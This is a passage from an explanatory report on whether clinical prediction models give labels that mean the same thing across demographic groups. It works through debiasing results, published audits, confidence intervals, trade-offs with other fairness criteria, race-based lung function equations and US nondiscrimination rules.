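| Income (Adult) | 0.831, 0.160 | 0.810, 0.058 | 0.825, 0.032 | 0.827, 0.036 |
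| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.652, 0.276 | 0.647, 0.097 | 0.645, 0.078 | 0.647, 0.068 |

Over five runs, reweighting had the smallest average gap on three of the four datasets, and IRMv1 was slightly better on Adult.

The comparison with implicit path alignment is less certain than it looks. On toxic comments, Zhao and colleagues obtained a gap of 0.091 and an accuracy of 0.745 for that method, whereas its inventors had reported 0.051 and 0.760. The method may be sensitive to its settings, and researchers tend to tune their own methods more carefully than the ones they compare them with.

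The COMPAS result also starts from an unusually poor baseline. The original COMPAS labels had a gap of about 0.05 in ProPublica's counts, and the model that Baumann and colleagues trained on the data had a gap of 0.035 between white and non-white defendants at a threshold of 0.5. Neither involved training for sufficiency, yet both gaps are smaller than the 0.068 that remained after reweighting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not perform very well on such a small dataset, so their method may mostly have fixed a problem that a simpler model would not have had.

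They also corrupted some training labels at random and found that accuracy and the gap changed little. This suggests that careless data entry does little harm, but it is weaker evidence about underdiagnosis, which affects some groups more than others.

### Recent methods and clinical data

Newer work strengthens the case against relying on methods built for other criteria. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained models whose representations reveal as little as possible about group membership. One version removed the information across the whole population, which leads to independence. The other removed it separately among people with and without the outcome, which leads to separation. Their reported differences in PPV and NPV imply these sufficiency gaps:

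| Dataset | Gap with ordinary training | Gap when aiming for independence | Gap when aiming for separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Dutch census | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Communities and crime | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.45 |

Aiming for independence also made the models much worse at ranking people. On the Dutch data, the chance that a random person with the outcome scored higher than a random person without it fell from 90% to 71%. Aiming for separation reduced it by only one percentage point. The sizes of these gaps can't be compared with those in the earlier tables, partly because the difference in base rates was deliberately widened in some of the experiments.

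Parikh and colleagues also ran experiments on two chest X-ray tasks, detecting fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart. But none of their methods was designed for sufficiency, so the study cannot show whether the methods of Shui and Zhao would work on medical images.

Other recent clinical work focuses on different measures. *FairGen* (2026) generates synthetic skin images, brain scans and chest X-rays to improve training for under-represented patients. Its main fairness results cover demographic parity and equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* (2026) tries to reduce bias in models that predict whether patients will stay in treatment for opioid addiction. It recommends that organisations use constrained training if they want to limit differences in true or false positive rates.

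Grazioso and colleagues consider sufficiency particularly desirable for clinical decision support, but they warn that enforcing it can perpetuate bias in the recorded outcomes. If doctors had missed more illness in group B than in group A, reducing the gap would not train the model to identify the patients they missed.

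## What do audits of clinical models find, and how certain are the figures?

Few audits of clinical models report both predictive values for each group. Where published figures allow the calculation, sufficiency gaps range from about 0.03 to 0.23, and a low-risk label can be wrong several times as often in one group as in another. Some of these figures are based on a few dozen patients, so chance could account for part of the differences.

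Many developers have not measured the fairness of their models. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (Rountree, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 highly cited papers, 23 on cardiovascular disease and 22 on COVID-19. Some papers compared how well a model ranked patients of different sexes or races, but none evaluated a fairness measure. The data would often have made this difficult, because a single group made up more than half of the participants in 13 of the 14 cardiovascular papers that recorded race or ethnicity. The search dates from November 2023 and covers only two diseases, so current practice may be better.

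Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, found 63 fairness measures, of which only 19 were designed for health care. They consider comparisons of PPV and NPV easy to interpret and potentially useful when reported together, but warn that the results depend on a threshold that may be arbitrary. They also found that researchers rarely report confidence intervals for fairness measures.

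### Heart disease: similar error rates, large gaps

In *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models*, Hourmozdi, Easton and colleagues (2025) tested models that detect transthyretin cardiac amyloidosis, a disease in which protein builds up in the heart muscle. The 3,368 patients came from a US health system with 11 hospitals. All had heart failure or confirmed amyloidosis, and 176 had the disease. One model, the Mayo ATTR-CM Score, adds up points for age, sex, high blood pressure and heart measurements. Two others, EchoNet-LVH and EchoGo Amyloidosis, analyse ultrasound videos.

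The researchers did not report sufficiency gaps, so the figures below are calculated from their rounded results for 302 Black and 2,666 white patients, at the thresholds the models' developers recommend.

| Model and threshold | PPV, Black patients | PPV, white patients | FOR, Black patients | FOR, white patients | Sufficiency gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo ATTR-CM Score, 6 points | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.083 | 0.017 | 0.23 |
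| EchoNet-LVH, 0.8 | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.104 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| EchoGo Amyloidosis, 0.06 | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.034 | 0.007 | 0.14 |

Hourmozdi and colleagues concluded that all three models carried a low risk of harm from racial bias. They gave most weight to false negative rates, because doctors in the United States miss this disease more often in Black patients. The conclusion is reasonable by that standard. EchoNet-LVH missed 46% of Black patients with the disease and 44% of white patients. But a Black patient with a negative result had a 10% chance of having the disease, about six times the chance for a white patient with the same result.

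Both comparisons are correct. About 20% of the Black patients had amyloidosis, compared with 4% of the white patients, which is why similar error rates came with such different predictive values. The Mayo score has almost the same error rates for both groups and the largest gap of the three.

The study's design influenced these base rates. The researchers selected about 19 patients without a diagnosis for each patient with one, to reach an overall rate of 5%. If they had included twice as many undiagnosed patients from each group, EchoNet-LVH's false omission rates would be about half as high. Its sufficiency gap would fall only from 0.12 to 0.11, because the difference in PPV would grow.

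*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* reports an audit of a model in use at several hospitals. Its performance also closely followed how common sepsis was in each group, with no major departures by age, sex, race or ethnicity.

### Lung cancer: two different kinds of gap

In *Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening*, Gaur, Vitale and colleagues (2025) tested models on 5,911 chest scans from a US trial of people with a long history of smoking. One model, Venkadesh21, estimates whether a growth in the lung is cancerous. At a threshold of 0.222, which gave an overall false positive rate of 10%, it detected 69% of the cancers in scans from white participants but 39% in scans from Black participants.

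The researchers did not publish predictive values, but their counts imply the following:

| Venkadesh21, threshold 0.222 | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Scans with cancer | 28 of 188 | 530 of 5,523 |
| PPV | 11 / 22 = 0.50 | 366 / 865 = 0.42 |
| False omission rate | 17 / 166 = 0.102 | 164 / 4,658 = 0.035 |

Sufficiency gap = ½ × (0.077 + 0.067) ≈ 0.07

Like group B, Black participants had cancer more often after either label. Their higher base rate could explain some of this, but the score probably also underestimated their risk, because a higher base rate usually goes with a higher true positive rate and theirs was much lower. Gaur and colleagues found that differences in the available clinical risk factors did not account for the lower true positive rate.

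They also tested a threshold of 0.06, which an international screening trial uses to decide who needs another scan after three months. At this threshold the gap is about 0.08, almost the same as before, but most of it now comes from PPV. The false omission rates are 0.054 for Black participants and 0.017 for white participants, so a negative result is still wrong about three times as often for Black participants.

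The second model, Sybil, shows a different pattern. Lung cancer was equally common in scans from men and women, at about 10%. With the threshold again set for a 10% false positive rate, the published rates imply a PPV of 0.42 for women and 0.37 for men, and a false omission rate of 0.040 for women and 0.054 for men. The gap is only about 0.03, but Sybil's positive and negative results were both more reliable for women. Raising men's scores would not fix this, because the model is less accurate at distinguishing people with cancer from those without it among men than among women.

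### Audits of calibration

The largest audit covers about 4.3 million people and examines Scotland's SPARRA score, which estimates a person's chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next year. Family doctors use the score to plan preventive care. *Differential behaviour of a risk score for emergency hospital admission by demographics* (Thoma, Rogers and colleagues, 2024) compares the scores from May 2016 with admissions and deaths over the following year, using every threshold from 1% to 99%.

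The score was well calibrated in essentially every group, yet the false omission rates differed between every pair of groups the researchers compared. Among people below the threshold, city residents had an emergency more often than rural residents, by up to about one percentage point. City residents above the threshold also had one more often. The score was accurate for both groups, so the difference came from how their risks were distributed, even though this pattern can suggest underestimated risk. The difference shrank after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and deprivation. The study often calls the false omission rate a "false negative rate".

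Thoma and colleagues also looked at why people with scores below 10% had emergencies. Accidents, self-harm and other external causes were especially common among the men. Medical records contain few signs of these events beforehand, so adjusting the score could not have made most of them predictable.

Other models had larger calibration errors. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) examined 160,016 emergency visits to one Boston hospital and 22,222 to another. It used groups that combined race, ethnicity and gender, such as Asian women. Before any correction, predicted and actual admission rates differed by an average of 8.3 percentage points at the first hospital and 11.1 at the second. Correcting the scores separately for race and gender reduced these errors to 7.4 and 8.6 points. Correcting for the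 combined groups reduced the errors to 6.5 and 8.0 points, with almost no change in how well the models ranked patients.

Predictions can be right on average for a group but wrong at particular levels of risk. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* reports that the number of predicted events matched the number observed for Black, white, male and female patients alike. But the typical error at a given level of risk was 1.5 percentage points for Black patients and between 0.8 and 1.2 for the other groups. Predictions that were too high for some Black patients must have balanced predictions that were too low for others. The errors were small, so the audit is still good evidence of reasonable calibration.

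### How far chance can move the figures

An audit examines a sample of patients, and another sample would give different predictive values. Group A's PPV of 0.60 and group B's of 0.70 each come from 200 flagged patients. The usual 95% confidence interval for the difference is:

0.10 ± 1.96 × √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.70 × 0.30 / 200) = 0.10 ± 0.09

The true difference could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.19. "95%" means that if analysts repeated the audit many times with new patients, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true difference.

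The NPV difference is also 0.10, but its interval is much narrower, from 0.07 to 0.13. This is because each group has 800 patients labelled low risk, and a rate close to 0 or 1 varies less by chance than one near the middle. Combining the PPV and NPV differences gives an interval of about 0.05 to 0.15 for the sufficiency gap. Most of this uncertainty comes from the PPVs, so the rarer label limits the precision of the whole measure.

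The lung cancer figures for PPV are imprecise because Venkadesh21 flagged only 22 scans from Black participants. The PPV difference of 0.08 has an interval of roughly −0.13 to 0.29, so it is unclear which group has the higher PPV. The difference in false omission rates is more certain, with an interval of about 0.02 to 0.11. Both intervals are probably too narrow because they treat every scan as independent, but the 5,911 scans came from only 3,492 people.

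A hospital can calculate in advance how many patients an audit needs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a PPV of 0.60 in one group and 0.70 in another, it needs about 350 flagged patients in each group. That requires 1,750 patients per group if the model flags 20% of patients, or 35,000 if it flags 1%.

### Why the measured gap is usually too high

Chance errors in a PPV difference are positive as often as negative, so they cancel over many audits, but not in the sufficiency gap, which uses absolute values. If two groups have equal PPVs, one sample might give a difference of +0.04 and another −0.04, and either would add 0.02 to the gap.

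Suppose that two groups both have a true PPV of 0.60 and a true NPV of 0.95, and that the model flags 20% of each. The true gap is 0, but audits would on average report:

| Patients in each group | Flagged in each group | Average measured gap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 0.008 |

An analyst who ranked many groups by their measured gaps would therefore tend to put the smallest groups at the top, even if the model worked equally well for everyone. The bias matters most when the true gap is small. For groups A and B, where the differences are large relative to the noise, the bias is less than 0.001.

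Measures of error rates can also show a disparity where none exists. *KAISEN* describes tests on invented patients, for whom the researchers knew whether there was a disparity. They compared true positive rates and false positive rates between groups and took the larger of the two differences. In a test where they had introduced no disparity between men and women, this difference still averaged 0.03.

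A permutation test shows how large a gap chance alone would produce. The analyst keeps each patient's label and outcome, shuffles group membership among patients with the same label, and recalculates the gap. Shuffling removes any real difference between the groups, so thousands of repetitions give the range of gaps to expect when the true gap is 0. For groups A and B, the shuffled gaps would average about 0.025, and fewer than one in a thousand would reach 0.10. *KAISEN* used the equivalent test for error rates, shuffling among patients with the same outcome.

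### Bootstrap intervals and auditing software

Formulas for confidence intervals become awkward for small groups and complicated measures. The bootstrap replaces the formula with repeated sampling:

1. Draw 1,000 patients at random from group A's 1,000, returning each one before drawing the next, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Do the same for group B.
3. Calculate the PPV difference in the new samples.
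4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If some patients have several scans or visits, the analyst should draw whole patients, with all their records, because drawing records one by one would make the interval too narrow.

*Fairmetrics* describes an R package that calculates bootstrap intervals for differences and ratios in PPV and NPV. Its PPV function, *eval_pos_pred_parity*, uses 2,500 bootstrap samples by default and accepts only two groups, according to the function's documentation. The package does not calculate the sufficiency gap, but a user can calculate it from the package's output.

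The package's authors demonstrate it on 1,776 intensive care patients with respiratory failure. They trained a model on 700 of them to predict death within 28 days, then tested it on the rest with a threshold of 0.41:

| | Women | Men | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 0.62 | 0.66 | −0.04 | −0.21 to 0.13 |
| NPV | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.02 | −0.02 to 0.06 |
| False negative rate | 0.38 | 0.62 | −0.24 | −0.39 to −0.09 |

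The predictive values imply a sufficiency gap of 0.03. Both intervals include zero, so the gap could easily be due to chance. But the PPV interval also includes a difference of 0.20, so these data do not show that the label means the same thing for women and men. The difference in false negative rates is much clearer. The model missed 62% of the men who died and 38% of the women who died. An analyst who looked only at the sufficiency gap would not have noticed this difference.

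A bootstrap interval for the sufficiency gap can't show whether a disparity exists. The gap is zero or more in every bootstrap sample, and almost never exactly zero, so the interval would nearly always exclude zero even if the groups were identical. The signed PPV and NPV differences are better for this test because they can be positive or negative.

Testing many groups also increases the risk of false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons and no real disparities, there is a 64% chance that at least one 95% interval will exclude zero. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes simultaneous intervals, which are widened so that there is a 95% chance that all of them contain the true values. The paper applies the method to PPVs in the COMPAS data, splitting Black defendants by sex and age. Several subgroups had PPVs consistent with that of white defendants. The clearest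 exceptions were younger men, whose PPVs were higher.

Clinical audits often don't adjust for the number of comparisons they make. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* reports an audit of a model that predicts deaths among intensive care patients. The researchers flagged five subgroups for weaker performance without making this adjustment. Two of them, 895 Black patients and 1,826 patients whose race was "other or unknown", had calibration errors of 2.4 and 3.0 percentage points in opposite directions. The researchers marked both for recalibration before anyone used the model.

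### When "no significant difference" means little

A small audit can miss a large disparity. *P-WIN deployment* describes a model that warns staff when children in intensive care are about to deteriorate. The model detected 83% of these events among white patients and 57% among Black patients. The researchers reported that the model was fair because the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). It would be more accurate to call the result inconclusive, because the confidence interval for Black patients ran from 33% to 81%. The model could be detecting events almost equally well in both groups, or missing two thirds of them in Black children.

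*KAISEN* suggests comparing each measured disparity with the smallest one the audit could reliably detect. In its invented data, error rates differed by 0.11 between age groups, but the test found no significant difference for any of 16 diseases. The test could reliably detect only differences of at least 0.33, so it had little chance of finding this one. For 12 of the 15 characteristics tested, the measured disparity was too small for the audit to detect reliably.

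A narrow interval around zero is much better evidence than the absence of a significant result, because readers can judge whether the largest error it allows would matter. Modenesi and colleagues, for example, detected no error in any set of similar patients for the model they trained on chronic conditions, and their intervals ruled out an average error larger than 0.25 conditions in any of the five main sets.

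### Outcomes that nobody recorded

Larger samples do not correct errors in the recorded outcomes. A severely ill patient with a low-risk label may never get the tests that would lead to a diagnosis, and the label will then count as correct.

Suppose doctors eventually diagnose all 40 severely ill patients with a low-risk label in group A, but only 60 of the 120 in group B. The 60 missed diagnoses would lower group B's measured false omission rate from 0.15 to 0.075. The measured difference in this rate between the groups would fall from 0.10 to 0.025, and the sufficiency gap from 0.10 to about 0.06, so the hospital would seem fairer.

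This could affect the amyloidosis study. The researchers excluded patients who had a diagnosis code for the disease without a clear negative test, but they did not test everyone else in the comparison group. Because doctors miss the disease more often in Black patients, the actual false omission rate for Black patients may be higher than the 10% calculated for EchoNet-LVH. The study also left out 1,432 of its 4,800 patients because at least one ultrasound model could not produce a reliable prediction for them. A hospital would still have to decide what to do with such patients.

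In the Boston study, the recorded outcome was hospital admission, which doctors decide. At the first hospital, 39% of white patients' visits ended in admission, compared with 14% of Black patients' visits. Differences in age or illness may explain some of the gap, but doctors may also have sent home some Black patients who needed to be admitted. If so, a model that predicts admissions accurately would repeat the mistake, and an audit that compares its predictions with admissions would not reveal it.

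### Predictions that change the outcome

Care that prevents the predicted outcome can make an accurate score look too high, as groups D and E showed. It can also reverse the direction of a difference between groups. Suppose extra care prevented a quarter of the severe illness among group B's flagged patients but none among group A's. Group B's PPV would fall from 0.70 to 0.525, below group A's 0.60. An analyst might conclude that the model was flagging group B's patients too readily, even though the PPV fell because the care was effective.

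This problem most affects audits of models already in use. Family doctors in Scotland had been using this version of SPARRA for about four years by May 2016, and Thoma and colleagues did not study what the doctors did in response to the scores. Some of the differences in PPV between groups could therefore reflect differences in care. The lung cancer audit avoids the problem because its scans date from 2002 to 2007, long before the models existed. However, today's patients and scanners may differ from those in the older data.

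### Differences within broad groups

Most audits compare a few broad racial categories, each of which can contain very different groups. Suppose the 800 patients labelled low risk in group B come from two communities of equal size. If 20 of 400 in one community and 100 of 400 in the other are severely ill, their false omission rates are 0.05 and 0.25. The audit would report 0.15 for group B, which is wrong for both communities. The first community has the same rate as group A, so the whole disparity between groups A and B comes from the second.

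*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) used 418,000 emergency department visits to test five risk scores across 26 detailed racial groups. US hospitals usually record broader categories, such as "Asian" for both Indian and Chinese patients. The scores' performance often varied more within the broad categories than between them, partly because the detailed groups had different outcome rates and partly because the same symptoms or test results indicated different risks in different groups.

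More recent audits still use broad categories, often because some groups are small. Thoma and colleagues combined all non-white Scots into one group, and 11.5% of people in their data had no recorded ethnicity. Those people were older on average, so leaving them out could distort the comparison. *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention* used a dataset with nine racial categories but analysed only white and Black patients. At the second hospital in the Boston study, the largest racial category was "other", which included people who had declined to answer.

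Dividing patients into smaller groups makes the estimates less certain. If an analyst split group B's 200 flagged patients into ten communities of 20, the difference between each community's PPV and group A's would have a margin of error of about ±0.21, compared with ±0.09 for group B as a whole.

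## Should a health system aim for a gap of zero?

A health system has good reason to want its labels to mean nearly the same thing for every group, but a gap of exactly zero is a poor target. A hospital can reach zero while missing most of the severely ill patients in one group, and a gap above zero sometimes does no harm.

### When staff see only the label

Keeping the gap small matters most where staff act on the label without seeing the score. Suppose a nurse can phone patients labelled low risk, and a call is worthwhile for anyone with at least a 12% chance of severe illness. In groups A and B together, 10% of low-risk patients are severely ill, so a nurse who knows only this figure will phone nobody. But in group B the figure is 15%, so all 800 of its low-risk patients should get a call.

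A nurse who knew each group's rate could phone only group B. Becker and colleagues expect unequal calibration to lead decision makers who can see both the score and the group to treat identical scores differently. In this example, the different treatment would be correct on average. But it would also make a patient's race part of the nurse's decision, and a nurse who had not seen the audit would have to guess which group needed the calls. If the predictive values were equal, nurses would not need to consider race or guess which group to call.

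The groups' false omission rates don't have to be exactly equal, though. Rates of 0.05 and 0.11 would lead the nurse to the same decision for both groups. Rates of 0.11 and 0.13 would lead to different decisions, although the gap is only a third as large. A hospital can therefore judge a gap by the decisions it changes.

Showing staff the score may help more than adjusting the labels. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023), in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models*, argue that a fair score should be about equally informative for every group. They ask for similar calibration and, beyond what sufficiency requires, a similar ability to separate people who have the outcome from people who don't.

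### Reaching zero without helping patients

Groups J and K each have 1,000 invented patients:

| | Group J | Group K |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 400, of whom 240 are severely ill | 20, of whom 12 are severely ill |
| Labelled low risk | 600, of whom 30 are severely ill | 980, of whom 49 are severely ill |
| PPV | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| NPV | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Severely ill patients found | 240 of 270 (89%) | 12 of 61 (20%) |

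The sufficiency gap is 0, yet the model finds 89% of the severely ill patients in group J and 20% in group K. Group K has less than a quarter as many severely ill patients as group J, but the model misses 49 in group K and 30 in group J. With a gap of 0, the detection rates can differ only because the base rates differ.

Becker and colleagues describe another way to reach zero, which is to give high-risk and low-risk members of a group the same intermediate score. Suppose everyone labelled low risk in group A has a 5% risk, while the 800 patients labelled low risk in group L consist of 40 with an 80% risk and 760 with a risk of about 1%. About 40 of the 800 will be severely ill, the same number as in group A. If the 200 patients labelled high risk in group L each have a 60% risk, the two groups will have identical tables. The hospital will give extra care to patients with a 60% risk and withhold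 it from patients with an 80% risk. No measure based on the four counts can detect this, whether it compares predictive values or error rates. It could happen by accident if the score left out a blood test that would have identified the 40 patients with an 80% risk.

The gap also doesn't measure whether flagged patients benefit. In both group J and group K, 60 of every 100 flagged patients would become severely ill without extra care. Suppose that giving 100 patients this care causes side effects and lost time as bad as 20 cases of severe illness. If the care prevents half of the severe illness in group J, it prevents 30 cases, which outweighs the harm. If it prevents only a quarter in group K, it prevents 15 cases, and the flagged patients in that group would have been better off without it.

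### Thresholds based on costs and benefits

Some researchers would therefore drop equal predictive values as a goal. In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) recommend a score that is calibrated and predicts well for each group, with a threshold based on how treatment affects patients.

This is the threshold that Baumann and colleagues' decision maker would use without a fairness requirement. If treating a healthy patient does 7 units of harm and treating an ill one does 13 units of good, the threshold is 7 / (7 + 13) = 0.35. It should be the same for every group if the harms and benefits are the same, as Corbett-Davies and Goel also argue. Equalising predictive values would then usually make decisions worse for some patients. Pfohl and colleagues conclude that predictive parity is likely to mislead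 when groups have different rates of the outcome.

They tested their approach on insurance records, using models that predict heart attacks and strokes over ten years to guide the use of statins. They compared ordinary training with methods that reduce differences in performance or error rates between groups, and measured net benefit, the good done by treatment minus its harm. After they adjusted the thresholds to correct for miscalibration, no alternative gave any group a greater net benefit than ordinary training on everyone's data. None of the alternatives aimed for equal PPVs and NPVs, so the case against that goal rests on the reasoning about thresholds, not on this experiment.

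Pfohl and colleagues also list cases where their advice may fail. A calibrated score can still predict poorly for one group. Patients may value the benefits and harms differently. The recorded outcome may be wrong more often in one group. Finally, a service with too few places can't use the best threshold.

Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, adapt net benefit so that it can be compared between groups:

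Subgroup net benefit = 1 − base rate + λ × [true positives − t / (1 − t) × false positives] / N

Here N is the size of the group, t is the best threshold, and λ is the effectiveness of treatment, from 0 (useless) to 1 (a complete cure). The first term, 1 − base rate, is how well off the group is without the model. With a threshold of 0.35 and a treatment that is half effective, the model raises group J's figure from 0.730 to 0.807 and group K's from 0.939 to 0.943. Group K gains much less but is still healthier, so someone who gives priority to the worse-off group might accept the difference.

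The researchers applied the formula to a diabetes model, using data from about 478,000 people in Britain. For every 10,000 people, the model raised the figure from 9,380 to 9,435 for Asian participants and from 9,801 to 9,808 for white participants. Both groups gained, and the difference shrank by 48. Enrolling a random 5% of people in the prevention programme would also have narrowed the difference, by 25, which would look like progress on a measure of equality alone, but only by making both groups worse off.

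A health service with limited capacity has to choose between groups. For a lung cancer model, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues supposed that a service could scan at most 3% of people. Across the best available combinations of thresholds, the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2 per 10,000, while the overall benefit varied by only 0.8. The service could therefore help that fifth considerably while giving up little overall benefit.

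Making predictions more equal may also do little to improve patients' outcomes. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, studied UTICalc, a calculator that estimates whether a young child with a fever has a urinary tract infection. After its developers replaced race with two other predictors, the difference in true positive rates between Black and non-Black children fell from 0.44 to 0.14. Expected utility, an average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by their probabilities, hardly changed (from 0.9504 to 0.9499).

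This evidence is weaker than it appears. Anderson and colleagues derived utility from medical bills, so a child's pain or lasting kidney damage counts only if it leads to a bill. The difference in utility between the two groups shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, but the change was not statistically significant in test data on only 292 children. Although the study compared true positive rates, not predictive values, its main lesson for both is that a hospital has to measure outcomes separately.

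### Finding the same share of ill patients

Some researchers think that when care is scarce, missed illness matters more than whether a label means the same thing for every group. Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Predictions*, prefer separation because it gives patients with similar needs a similar chance of being found. They draw on John Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. The model for groups J and K is unfair by this standard.

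Wang and colleagues' own measure compares patients across groups. When a patient in one group falls ill sooner than a patient in another, it estimates how often the model gives the first patient the higher risk. This suits a waiting list, where patients compete for places. Wang and colleagues also argue that a perfectly calibrated score can rank patients entirely wrongly, which is an overstatement. With perfect calibration, patients with higher scores are ill more often, so the ranking can be uninformative but not backwards.

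Petersen and colleagues raise a similar concern, showing that a score can be calibrated and rank patients equally well within each group, yet still lead to an unfair distribution of places. They suggest, as one possible standard, that each group's share of the places should match its share of the people who have the outcome. Group K has 18% of the severely ill patients in groups J and K but only 5% of the high-risk labels.

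However, equalising true positive rates can produce many false alarms. Suppose all 980 patients labelled low-risk in group K have a 5% risk. To find 54 of the group's 61 severely ill patients, about the same share as in group J, the hospital would have to flag another 840 people, of whom only 42 would be severely ill. If the 980 instead include a few high-risk patients whom the score missed, a better model could find them with few false alarms. The low true positive rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show which of these is true. A hospital could also equalise the rates by missing more severely ill patients in group J, but that would help nobody.

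### Is an unequal label unfair to anyone?

If the predictions in Hedden's coin example are fair despite their unequal predictive values, then equal predictive values aren't necessary for fairness. The argument is convincing on that point, but a gap can still be evidence of a problem, just as a fever can be a good reason to examine a patient even if its cause is harmless. The nurse's mistake about group B also does harm whether or not anyone has been unfair.

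Grote and Keeling judge fairness by the clinician's final decision. Their main example is a model that estimates knee pain from X-rays. The usual grading scale, which comes from research on white British people in the 1960s, explains little of the extra pain that Black patients report, while the model explains much more of it. Grote and Keeling suppose that the model is also more accurate for Black patients than for white patients, and they defend its use if the resulting diagnoses are fair. A hospital that insisted on a gap of zero might have to reject such a model.

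Grote and Keeling's position depends on doctors noticing and correcting a model's errors, which they admit is hard when the model is opaque and time is short. In the hospital that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors did little to correct the racial disparity in the score.

### Lung function: one test, several uses

In lung medicine, doctors chose something close to sufficiency, and the choice caused difficulties outside the clinic. A spirometer measures how much air a person can breathe out. Doctors compare the result with the amount expected of a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. From 2005, two leading professional societies recommended equations that also included race. These gave lower expected volumes for Black patients, so the same measured volume looked closer to normal in a Black patient than in a white one.

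Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, analyse the societies' later switch to an equation that averages across races. They describe 2012 research that found Black and white patients with the same measured lung volume had the same risk of death. Race-specific scores hid this, because a Black patient with the same score as a white patient had a lower lung volume. In this report's terms, the race-specific scores satisfied independence but violated sufficiency. They conclude that the new scores satisfy sufficiency and violate independence, which seems appropriate for clinical care.

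Only part of the evidence tests sufficiency directly. Several of the studies behind the switch tested whether race-specific equations predicted deaths or symptoms more accurately, not whether the same score meant the same risk in every group. Adibi and Sadatsafavi show the danger of judging equations by how well they predict deaths. They built a deliberately bad equation that sets the same expected volume for everyone, whatever their age or height, and it predicted deaths over ten years better than either real equation. Even equal risk at the same score doesn't guarantee equal predictive values once doctors apply a cut-off for "abnormal".

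Employers and insurers use the same test for other purposes. Some jobs, such as firefighting, require a minimum lung function, and more Black applicants may fall below that minimum under the race-averaged equation. In 1978, a US workplace standard for cotton dust required an adjustment for race to prevent discrimination against Black job applicants. An adjustment that may delay a patient's diagnosis can therefore help an applicant get hired. No single version of the score can satisfy both independence and sufficiency when the groups' outcome rates differ, so the choice of version has to depend on how the score is used.

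Whether to aim for a gap of zero also depends on a judgement about causes. If pollution or poverty has damaged people's lungs, an equation that treats the damage as normal will hide it. Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate that using the race-averaged equation amounts to assuming that such causes explain 62% of the difference in lung function between Black and white Americans, whereas they cite an empirical estimate of 26%. Patients may also disagree with professionals. In an international survey of 994 adults, 40% preferred the race-specific equations and 28% preferred the race-averaged one.

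### What US law requires

The main US federal rule on discrimination through clinical algorithms imposes general duties but does not require equal PPVs and NPVs across groups. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued the rule in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which covers health programmes that receive federal money. Section 92.210 of the rule, available on GovInfo, addresses discrimination in the use of "patient care decision support tools". Healthcare providers may not use these tools to discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, according to a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections*. The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections* adds that organisations using the tools must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination.

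Section 92.210 is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only where they extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. A Federal Register notice (2026) lists the affected provisions, which do not include § 92.210. HHS said in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the rule's protections on race, colour, national origin, age and disability.

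Another change may make a sufficiency gap less useful as legal evidence. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a new HHS rule under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. HHS no longer uses disparate impact, the unequal effects of a policy that is neutral as written, to determine discrimination under that law. A sufficiency gap is evidence of unequal effects but not of intent to discriminate. The change could also affect how HHS enforces § 92.210, because Section 1557 builds on Title VI. States and other countries have their own rules, which may be stricter.

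A hospital that set different thresholds by race to reach a gap of zero could break these laws, which most clearly forbid treating patients differently because of their race.

### What to report beside the gap

For groups A and B, a report of "sufficiency gap 0.10" would leave out most of what the hospital needs to know. A short table gives much more:

| | Group A | Group B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
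| PPV | 0.60 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| False omission rate | 0.05 | 0.15 | +0.10 |
| True positive rate | 0.75 | 0.54 | −0.21 |
| False positive rate | 0.095 | 0.081 | −0.014 |

The plus signs in the first two rows fit the pattern of underestimated illness. The third row shows that the model misses 46% of severely ill patients in group B, compared with 25% in group A. As with the lung cancer model Venkadesh21, a lower true positive rate despite a higher base rate is a reason to check whether the score understates the group's risk. Others could check this if they had the four counts for each group and calibration curves.

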